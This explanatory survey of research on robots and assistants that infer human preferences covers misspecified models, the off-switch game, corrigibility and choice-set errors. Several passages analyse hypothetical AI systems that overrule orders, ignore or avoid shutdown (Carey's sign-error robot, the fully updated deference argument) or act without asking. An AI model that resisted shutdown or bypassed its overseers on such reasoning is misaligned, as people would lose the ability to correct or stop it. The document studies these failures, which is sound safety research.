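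With a correct human model and prior, the robot does at least as well on average by deciding for itself as by obeying. The optimal robot updates its posterior on every order so far, including the latest, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It can always follow the order, so it disobeys only when it expects to do at least as well. If the person never makes mistakes, the order is best under every θ that is still possible, and the optimal robot always obeys. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain over obeying, although it learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence.

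The guarantee fails when the model is wrong, as it was for the habitual crisps eater.

### A wrong rationality parameter

Milli and colleagues first examine the error of assuming a wrong β. As with the lunches, this only rescales a maximum likelihood estimate, because β and θ enter the Boltzmann formula only as a product. If the true β is 2 and the robot assumes 1, its estimate of every weight in θ doubles. Every action's score doubles too, so a robot that uses maximum likelihood acts the same way whatever positive β it assumes.

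The optimal Bayesian robot lacks this protection because its prior doesn't rescale with β. Suppose its prior is 80% that the person prefers coffee by 1 and 20% that they prefer tea by 1. The person then orders tea, which multiplies the odds in favour of tea by exp(β). If the robot assumes β = 1, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so it still serves coffee. If it assumes β = 2, they rise to 1.85, so it serves tea. A maximum likelihood robot would serve tea in both cases.

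A robot that estimates θ by maximum likelihood is also more obedient at the start. Milli and colleagues prove that it follows the first order whenever some θ would make that order the best action. They have to limit the size of θ because larger weights always fit a single order better. No other robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient to the first order. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may therefore prefer this approximation to the theoretically optimal robot.

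### Missing and surplus features

A robot that lacks a feature the person cares about is in a worse position. Suppose a person chooses between two lunches each day. One lunch is tastier by 1 unit, and half the time that lunch is also healthier by 1 unit. The other half, the other lunch is healthier by 1 unit. The person values each unit of taste at 1 and each unit of health at 2, and has β = 1. They order the lunch that is better in both ways 95% of the time. When the tastier and healthier lunches are different, they order the healthier one 73% of the time.

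A robot that knows only about taste sees the person order the tastier lunch 61% of the time. It infers that the person mildly prefers tastier food, treats the other orders as mistakes and always brings the tastier lunch.

| Robot | Orders followed | Average loss per lunch, compared with the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Knows taste and health | 84% | 0 |
| Always obeys | 100% | 0.21 |
| Knows only taste | 61% | 0.50 |

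The robot that models only taste disobeys more often than the robot with the right features, and the person would be better off with a robot that always obeyed. More orders won't help, because the robot has already settled on the best explanation of the person's orders that uses only taste.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. They drew the person's weights and each action's features at random from a normal distribution, set β to 0.5, and varied how many features a maximum likelihood robot modeled. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and their autonomy advantage could be negative. Robots with surplus, irrelevant features were more obedient than a robot with the right ones, because the extra weights let them interpret some mistaken orders as preferences. They still did better than blind obedience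 and eventually reached the maximum advantage, because with enough orders they learned that the surplus weights were zero.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. That is good advice for this simulation, where the robot receives many orders and an extra feature only slows learning. It is less clearly right for a robot that learns from a few demonstrations, because an irrelevant feature may happen to vary with what the person wants in them.

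### A test that uses the first ten orders

A robot could also check whether its features are adequate before it overrules anyone. Milli and colleagues base this check on their result about first orders. A maximum likelihood robot that has seen only one order will follow it as long as some θ makes that order the best action. For example, if three lunches have taste scores of −1, 0 and 1, no weight on taste makes the middle one the single best choice. A person who orders it must have made a mistake or must care about something besides taste.

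In the test, the robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it works out whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence. If the share of matches is close to 100%, it starts acting on its own estimate of θ, now based on all the orders. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots that used this test did better than ordinary maximum likelihood robots when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

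The test detects a missing feature only if the remaining features fail to explain some order. When there are two lunches to choose from, a robot that knows only taste can explain any single order, since the person might like tasty food or dislike it. The robot would pass the test, then overrule the person and leave them worse off. With ten actions, nine features are enough to explain any single order, barring coincidences, so a robot that knew nine of the ten features in the simulation would always pass too.

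*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a robot that predicts every order perfectly and still does harm. The person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but a programming error makes the robot treat the two as the same action. The robot sees the person order that action every time, as it expected, so it passes the test. From then on it performs the bad version in every round.

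Carey argues that a check for one kind of error leaves the robot exposed to the others. The proof that autonomy can't hurt assumes a correct posterior, so it doesn't apply to a robot with the wrong reward features or the wrong model of its actions. Carey therefore wants shutdown commands to work through a small, separately verified module. The test is still useful because it catches some missing features after ten rounds of obedience, but passing it is weak evidence that the robot's model is right.

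### Corrections that a robot arm can't explain

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use a low β as the warning sign. Their robot estimates β along with θ, and β comes out high for any θ that explains the person's behaviour well. If β is low for every θ, the person seems to be acting almost at random under every preference the robot considers, and the robot concludes that its set of possible preferences is inadequate. Doubling θ and halving β gives the same predictions, so the robot considers only weight vectors of length 1 to make the value of β meaningful.

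In the first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot spread its probability over all the weights and favoured the lowest values of β.

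The method failed when the two aims overlapped. From another starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then confidently inferred that these people cared about the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. For speed, the robot estimates β from how much effort the push wasted:

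β = k / (2λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the assumed cost of effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table. Someone who twists the arm to level the cup may also lower it a little, but a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so β is low. In pushes from 12 more people, β was significantly higher when they were trying to correct a known feature.

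Bobu and colleagues used these pushes to calibrate a robot that learns less from a correction when the robot's features are less likely to explain it. They compared it with a robot that uses a fixed β and treats every push as if its features could explain the push. Another 12 people pushed both robots to correct a cup that was too high or tilted, and in half the tasks the robot lacked the relevant feature.

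The robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and there was no significant difference when the robot knew the feature (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't think the robot understood the task better or was more successful at it. This is to be expected, because the robot had only avoided learning the wrong thing and still didn't know what they wanted.

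Milli and colleagues' robot obeys when it detects signs of a missing feature, whereas this one mostly disregards the correction and continues with its earlier plan. That can be sensible if the push was an accident, but it frustrates a person who has a good reason that the robot can't represent. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar estimate of β to give control back to the person. Its robot arm helps a person steer it by keyboard towards one of several known goals. The person keeps full control while β for the most likely goal is 1 or lower, and a 1/β share of control when β is higher.

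Probabilities over the known goals would be a poor guide here, because they must add up to 1. In one test, the person steered towards a goal that the robot didn't know. The probability of a wrong goal quickly rose to 1, only because the other known goal fitted even worse. But β stayed low enough to leave the person in control. In a simulated version of the task, 11 users had less error and effort on unfamiliar tasks with this robot than with one that always assumed β = 1. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could help with those too.

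Both methods can confuse a missing preference with a careless person. Zurek and colleagues note that a very clumsy user with a familiar goal may seem to want something new. Bobu and colleagues' method can't distinguish a low β caused by missing features from one caused by a person who doesn't follow the Boltzmann rule. They also warn that a richer set of possible preferences can explain almost any single demonstration, so the robot needs more data, and more varied data, to detect that something is missing. The extra features that make Milli and colleagues' robot more obedient would therefore make any features it still lacks harder to detect.

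### Asking about features and adding new ones

A low β shows that something is wrong but not what. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. This feature is already on the robot's list, but the person may not have paid attention to it. The robot gives each feature its own β and checks how much it varies between demonstrations. If every path keeps the cup level but the distance to the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

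In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. On a scale where 1 is the best possible reward, the learned reward function improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The improvement depended on giving the named feature more weight when learning from the new demonstrations. Without that extra weight, the reward function got worse by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. The experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself.

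*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons between two movements that differ in the uncertain feature. In simulations, this improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13.0% over standard questions after five answers. Telling people which feature to focus on helped further in a study with 12 participants. But in simulations where only one feature was uncertain, performance rose and then fell as the robot asked more questions, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

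Neither method can recover a feature that isn't on the robot's list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses this with spoken or written corrections. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, a language model writes code for a new feature that measures the distance to the laptop. The language model can also broaden the feature to cover all electronics and remove features that no longer matter.

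The paper argues that a robot shouldn't only add features, because its list of features becomes redundant or too narrow. In a simple navigation test, a method that could only add features earned the maximum reward when a feature was missing. When an existing feature needed broadening, its reward was only 59% of the way from the worst to the best. The paper's approach still relies on the person to notice the mistake and on the language model to infer what they meant.

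Physical corrections are often more ambiguous than words, since pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup nearby. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let people move the laptop instead of the arm while the robot repeats the same motion. In a small test with examples the researchers made themselves, one of their models learned from these edits that the laptop mattered and the cup didn't. No model learned this from corrections to the arm.

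## A misinformed assistant and the off switch

In the supervision game, the robot could overrule any order, including the order to stop, which is the one people most need it to follow. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist that order even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is.

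### Why uncertainty favours deferring

The robot has a plan whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** It carries out the plan without giving the person a say, for example by disabling the off switch. The person gets U.
- **Switch itself off.** The person gets 0.
- **Defer.** It announces the plan and waits. The person either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

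A rational person lets the plan go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring then yields U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, so it never does worse than the other two options. Its advantage over the better of them is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term is the gain over switching off, which comes from the good plans that still go ahead. The second is the gain over acting, which comes from the bad plans that the person stops. Both are positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, however confident it is that the plan is good.

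*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Alice refuses the other 40% of the time, which avoids an average loss of 20 (0.4 × 20 = 8).

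The argument requires that whether the switch is pressed depends on U. If something unrelated to U, such as lightning, operated the switch, deferring would yield a fixed fraction of the plan's average value, which can't beat the better of acting and switching off.

### Mistaken presses

People sometimes press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They model a Boltzmann-rational person, who lets the plan go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). If the robot's distribution over U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring becomes

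Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the person's probability of agreeing rises with U. A correction is any decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose from corrections if they were random.

A more certain robot gains much less from deferring. If the mean is 10 and the person is perfectly rational, deferring is worth about 4 more than acting when the standard deviation is 20, but only 0.04 more when it is 5. If the person instead gives the wrong answer at some fixed rate, the less certain robot keeps deferring until that rate reaches about 22%, while the more certain one stops at 0.4%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any distribution over U and any pattern of human error, and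 shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Neth gives a similar example with the hotel. Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 and asking a rational Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob expects to do better by booking without asking. Her answer could be misleading because the line is noisy or because she deceives herself about what she wants.

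Good decision-makers usually welcome free information, but Neth explains that deferring also commits Rob to following Alice's answer. If 2% of answers are misleading and Alice says no, Rob still gives a probability of about 16% that she would like the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she likes it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so the booking still looks worth about 2.8. Rob would be happy to hear her answer, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

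If Rob's distribution is accurate, this does Alice no harm on average. At a 2% error rate, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 39.68. The outcome can be much worse if the distribution is wrong.

### A prior that rules out the truth

Now suppose Rob wrongly thinks the booking is worth between 10 and 60, and Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Rob expects booking at once to be worth 35 and asking first to be worth 0.95 × 35 = 33.25, because he believes every refusal would be a mistake. He therefore books the hotel, even if it is really worth −20 to Alice. If he had asked, she would have refused 95% of the time and lost only 1 on average.

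Rob stops asking mainly because his prior is wrong. With the original range of −40 to 60, the same 5% error rate reduces the value of asking from 18 to 16.7, still well above 10. Rob would keep asking until Alice was wrong about 31% of the time. With the range of 10 to 60, he stops asking at any error rate above zero.

Alice can't correct Rob by objecting, either. Rob's prior gives zero probability to the hotel being bad for her, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Rob can only interpret her objections as errors, just as the robot that knew only about taste treated orders for healthy lunches as mistakes.

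### A sign error in the reward function

Carey constructs an example in which the robot's prior is right but a programmer may have made a mistake in the reward function. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the robot's code has a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The robot doesn't account for the possibility of this error.

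The person recommends an action, and the robot then chooses one. With the best possible recommendations, the outcomes are:

| θ | Robot's reward function | Robot's action | True value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | Risky | 2 | 45% |
| 0 | Sign error | Risky | 2 | 5% |
| 1 | Correct | Safe | 1 | 45% |
| 1 | Sign error | Risky | −50 | 5% |

The last row contributes −2.5 to the average, and the other three together contribute 1.45. The person therefore can't do better than −1.05, whatever strategy they use, and would be better off without the robot.

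The faulty robot ignores the person because it thinks the risky action is better for both values of θ. An order to take the safe action is equally unlikely under both, so it carries no information about θ. The robot treats the order as one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make.

An off switch that the person can use after the robot has started on the risky path doesn't help. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so it ignores the order to shut down as well.

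Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to obey a shutdown order. The person can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path anyway. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

This protection fails if the robot can avoid the place where the person can shut it down. The faulty robot avoids the forced shutdown because it expects to gain by staying on. There is again a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, and no human strategy has a positive average payoff.

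One fix is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down. But a working robot would then shut itself down too, so the person would get nothing from a working robot or a misinformed one. A subtler fix, called utility indifference, gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. In the version that Carey tests, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward. If avoiding the switch would slightly increase its reward, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, it avoids the switch. If both options give exactly the same reward, the robot's choice is undefined.

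The earlier theorems don't cover the faulty robot. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof, a robot has a positive reason to defer only if it thinks the plan might be bad, and the faulty robot doesn't think so. Milli and colleagues' guarantee requires a correct posterior, which the faulty robot lacks. Carey adds that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar failures.

### What the framework promises

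Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off. Carey takes four requirements from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. The system should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to press the button itself. Any systems it creates should also obey shutdown commands. Carey's examples violate each of the four requirements.

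Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a robot has an incentive to accept oversight when it is uncertain about its objective, but they proved this only for a single decision. They warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, and they left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

They also warned against making the robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian learner. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

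Carey's examples therefore don't refute anything they proved. The disagreement is about what an off switch is for. Carey regards it as a last resort for when every other safeguard has failed, so a guarantee that holds only when the prior and reward function are error-free is missing when people would need the switch. Carey's preferred alternative, a small verified shutdown module, is also demanding. The robot must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

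In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax three other assumptions of the off-switch game, starting with the assumption that it has only one round. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible plans. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that this plan is bad, but the second might still be good and there are 99 rounds left. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second plan in the next round.

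A small change to the game fixes this by letting the person also answer "wait", so they can reject one plan and keep the robot running for another. If they order it to shut down instead, the robot can infer that it has nothing better to offer and so has no reason to stay on.

The other two assumptions are that the person is rational and that asking carries no penalty, and meeting one makes the other harder to meet. People judge long, complicated plans badly, so the robot could ask about one simple step at a time. But a household robot that asks before picking up each mug is close to useless. Once questions carry a penalty, the best robot will sometimes act without asking. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 5, any penalty above 0.04 would be enough to make it do so.

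Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured that their robots, when they fail, typically pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. But Carey's faulty robot does carry out the rejected plan, so the reassurance depends on the robot having a roughly correct model.

A commenter on their essay argues that human irrationality does little harm if the robot has an exact model of how the person errs and its prior includes the person's true values, so misspecification is the more important problem. The hotel example supports this, since a 5% error rate caused harm with the wrong prior but not with the wide one. One of the essay's authors agreed that the problem is severe. Because it seems impossible to remove all error from a human model, this author preferred systems that tolerate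 such errors, possibly by maintaining several human models.

### Fully updated deference

Another limit of the game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, is that the robot can learn about U only from the off switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, develops this into a general objection.

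In the article's example, an AI considers three descriptions of what people want, all equally likely. It starts to act on the first and sees its programmers walk towards the off switch. It concludes that the first description is wrong and that the second or third must be right.

Suppose the AI could now pursue a compromise worth 30 under either description, but could achieve 100 if it knew which description was right. The programmers do know, and they will achieve 50 by themselves if they shut the AI down. The AI prefers shutdown to the compromise. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which description is right, and then achieve the 100. An AI that expects to learn more later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now.

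Making the AI believe that it can't learn the right description from people wouldn't prevent this. The AI was willing to let the programmers take over only because it believed that their actions reflected the right description, and with that belief it can learn the description by watching them. If it believes instead that human behaviour is no evidence of the right description, it has no reason to defer. It will eventually stop learning and act on an average of the possibilities that remain.

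Arbital accepts that a prior that reliably led the AI to people's true values would solve most of the problem, and that nobody would then need the AI to defer. The objection matters when the prior leaves out the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about this dispute, illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI might well ask people about the colour, because it is uncertain about that, but it is already certain that it should make paperclips.

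Fully updated deference is therefore a long-run version of Rob's mistake with the hotel. Uncertainty makes a system easier to correct only on the questions it is uncertain about, and only until it settles them. A system might still defer for a long time if it learns slowly, and its designers could use that time to improve its prior.

Arbital suggests looking for an AI that expects its reasoning to go wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including the fact that people want to shut it down. Such an AI would have to believe that the programmers would do better. It is hard to see how to build this belief into an ordinary Bayesian learner, which always treats its updated beliefs as the best guide to action.

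### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The person in their model is perfectly rational, the assistant shares the person's goal, and neither has a wrong model of the other. They find that the best joint strategy can still involve the assistant acting without asking.

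In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. Otherwise it is:

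| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so they agree. The overall average is 1.

The person and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code pays 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, and they agree only if they have version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to 7/4. However, the assistant will sometimes run legacy code on version 2.0, for a payoff of −1, when a fully informed person would have stopped it.

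Here the assistant could tell the person which code it has. The person could then make every decision correctly, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. It may not work when the assistant knows far more than it can explain.

The assistant can defer less when the person knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the person knows only the first digit of their version. If the person knows the full number, the assistant's best strategy is to run one of the two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, although the person has less control. Garber and colleagues also find cases where the assistant defers less when it has less information or can send more messages.

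An assistant that bypasses the person is therefore not necessarily misinformed. Someone who sees it run code without asking can't tell from that alone whether it is following a good joint strategy or has a wrong prior, which makes errors harder to detect. Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs in such a game may leave out some of what the person cares about, in which case the strategy with the best payoff may not be desirable. They haven't established how often cases like theirs occur in practice.

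### A robot that learns before it decides

In the original game, the robot's distribution over U is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns it from the person's choices. In the paper's example, a person compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. These comparisons are the message, and the robot uses them to estimate the person's taste. The robot then has a new recipe and must decide whether to cook it, keep the old one or let the person choose.

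The main conclusion is the same as that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the person sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about the person's taste, although uncertainty alone isn't always enough. If messages also carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because it would incur the penalty and learn nothing from asking.

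Benavoli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated tastes and 30 noisy comparisons for each. They estimated the person's taste in four ways. Three gave the robot a range of possible tastes, and it sometimes deferred. The fourth kept only the most probable taste, as an ordinary neural network would, and the robot never deferred. They conclude that designers should avoid learning methods that don't represent uncertainty.

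In the supervision game, a robot with a single estimate was unusually obedient at first, but it could adjust that estimate to fit the order. Here the person has not yet judged the new recipe when the robot decides whether to ask, and a single estimate gives the robot no reason to ask.

Benavoli and colleagues' advice addresses overconfidence but not a prior that excludes the truth. Rob's prior already covered a range of possibilities, from 10 to 60, and Rob still didn't ask. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that the prior and the amount of noise in the person's choices are common knowledge. They say this is unlikely to hold in real applications, and they leave the question of how the results depend on the prior to future work.

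### Agents that would rather not know

Neth also questions whether AI systems will always choose to learn what people prefer. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem shows that an agent never expects free information to make its decisions worse on average, if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule.

Some designs would violate the first assumption. Many people give extra weight to the worst outcome, and they may want an assistant that does the same. Such an assistant can have a reason to avoid evidence, because it also gives extra weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead it. An assistant that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also refuse information that takes no effort to get.

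The second assumption is difficult for any real machine to satisfy. Exact Bayesian updating is so hard to compute that large systems can at best approximate it, and a sophisticated system's model of itself would include this limitation. Neth argues that if a system assigns any nonzero probability to updating wrongly, it should refuse free information in some situations. The argument doesn't show that an assistant would often face such situations.

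Neth argues that even an assistant that defers in nearly every case may not be good enough, because a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. The example, another of Russell's, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Neth also sees no good reason to expect failures to be extremely rare, since misleading statements about preferences are common.

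An assistant with a good prior may be right to ignore a misleading answer, but one with a strange prior may ignore a sincere answer. The off-switch game was attractive because the robot would always defer, so designers wouldn't need to write down the correct reward function. Neth points out that once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over people's preferences, and that the correct prior is presumably as hard to write down as the correct reward function.

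## Wrong assumptions about which options the person had

A learner with a sensible prior and the right model of how people choose can still go wrong if it is mistaken about which options the person had. A choice shows only that the person preferred one option to the others available to them. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) describes how, at one extreme, someone who could have taken anything on a list reveals that they prefer their choice to everything else on it and, at the other, someone who had only one option reveals nothing about their preferences.

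*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about which options the person had. In its example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that believes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

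The denominator of the Boltzmann formula is a sum over the choice set, which is every option the person had. The person chooses from their real choice set, but the learner has to use the one it assumes. If the learner includes an option that was never available, that option adds a term to the sum, and the term is larger the more the person would have liked the option. This makes the person's actual choice seem less likely under their true reward function, so the learner favours reward functions in which the unavailable option is worth less.

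### A dish that had sold out

Suppose a person with β = 1 values soup at 2, salad at 1 and crisps at 0. The canteen has run out of soup, so they take the salad. The learner's model includes soup as an available option. The learner compares the true values with an alternative in which soup is worth 0 and the other values are the same.

| Options in the sum | Chance of salad if soup is worth 2 | Chance of salad if soup is worth 0 |
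|---|---|---|
| Salad, crisps (correct) | 73% | 73% |
| Soup, salad, crisps (assumed) | 24% | 58% |

With the correct set of options, this lunch is no evidence about soup, but with the assumed set it multiplies the odds that soup is worth 0 by 2.35. A choice of crisps would have the same effect, because the two hypotheses differ only in the denominator of the choice probability. Ten lunches without soup multiply the odds by more than 5,000. A maximum likelihood learner that could give soup any value would lower its estimate of that value without limit.

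When soup returns to the menu, an assistant that relies on this learner will order salad. Adding features wouldn't help, because the learner can already represent the person's true preferences.

### Sets that are too small, too large or overlapping

Freedman and colleagues sort the possible errors by how the set of options the learner assumes relates to the set the person really had, and by whether the person could choose the best option across both sets. They leave out cases where the person picks something outside the learner's assumed set. In those cases, the learner observes a choice it had assumed was impossible, and should fall back on some safe behaviour.

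| Class | Learner's set | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small: omits real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large: adds unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlapping: omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlapping | No | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a set that only omits real options can't contain a better one than the person had.

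The regret figures come from four simulated grids with lava and a goal worth 2. A simulated person showed the best route in their choice set, and the robot used that route to infer how much they cared about lava and about the time taken. Regret is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the same route and the correct choice set. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes moves the robot's estimate closer to the truth by chance.

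The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The average was also close to zero whenever the person could choose the best route. It was clearly highest, at 2.059, when the learner's set overlapped with the real one and only the learner's set contained the best route. That exact figure is unreliable because each class had only 24 trials, and a single trial with a regret of 24.7 contributed half of the average.

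Freedman and colleagues prove that errors about the person's set of options cancel out on average under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from either set, and mistaking the first set for the second must be as likely as the reverse. The robot's inference depends only on the choice it sees and the set it assumes. Suppose it earns 5 when it assumes the small set and 6 when it assumes the large one. Wrongly assuming the small set then loses 1, and wrongly assuming the large set gains 1. A designer who always errs in the same direction can't rely on this cancellation.

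### When the choice looks like the worst one

Now suppose the canteen has run out of soup and salad. The only alternative to crisps is a stale roll, worth −1, so the person takes the crisps. The learner compares the person's true values with the exact opposite, in which the roll is the best dish and soup the worst.

| Options the learner assumes | Effect on the odds of the opposite values |
|---|---|
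| Crisps, roll (correct) | Divided by 2.7 |
| Soup, salad, crisps, roll (too large) | Multiplied by 2.7 |
| Soup, salad, crisps (overlapping) | Multiplied by 7.4 |

The overlapping set omits the roll, the only dish worse than crisps, so the person seems to have picked the worst dish on the menu, and the learner infers the reverse of their preferences. When the set includes the roll, the inference is still wrong, but the choice of crisps over the roll provides some evidence of the person's true preferences.

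The same thing happened in one of the grids. The person could show only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. When the robot assumed too large a set of routes, it inferred that the person disliked lava but liked long walks. When the robot's assumed set only overlapped with the real one, the person's route was the longest in the assumed set and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to walk as far and cross as much lava as possible.

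In another experiment, the person assumed, as people plausibly might, that a demonstration had to end at the goal. They therefore never considered a lava-free route that stopped elsewhere, and showed a long route through lava instead. The robot wrongly assumed they had considered and rejected the lava-free route, which led to a regret of 0.666.

### Which way to err

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large set, because a set that includes all the person's real options can't produce the worst class of error. They also suggest that a robot could check its assumptions with the person when a choice looks implausible. Their figures only weakly support the idea that a large set helps. The average regret of −0.04 in class A2 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the true value may well be zero, and a large set can also lead to class B2.

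*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) recommends that a learner underestimate the person's options rather than overestimate them. In its example, a person uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry coffee, and spills at least three quarters of it however hard they try. A robot that thinks they could have kept the cup upright infers that they want to spill coffee. The paper proves that, when the person is perfectly rational, a learner that assumes too large a set of options can become certain of the wrong reward function. If the assumed set is too small, the worst outcome is that the learner learns nothing, because the person's choice is still the best one in the smaller set and so the true reward function remains possible.

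The two papers disagree about which sets make a learner overconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that large sets do, and find the same in simulations with people who make mistakes. In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, small sets tended to cause overconfidence and large ones underconfidence. This may be partly because, in the proof, an extra option can only rule out reward functions. Under the Boltzmann rule, an extra option that the person likes almost as much as their choice makes that choice less probable given the true reward function, which can leave the learner less certain.

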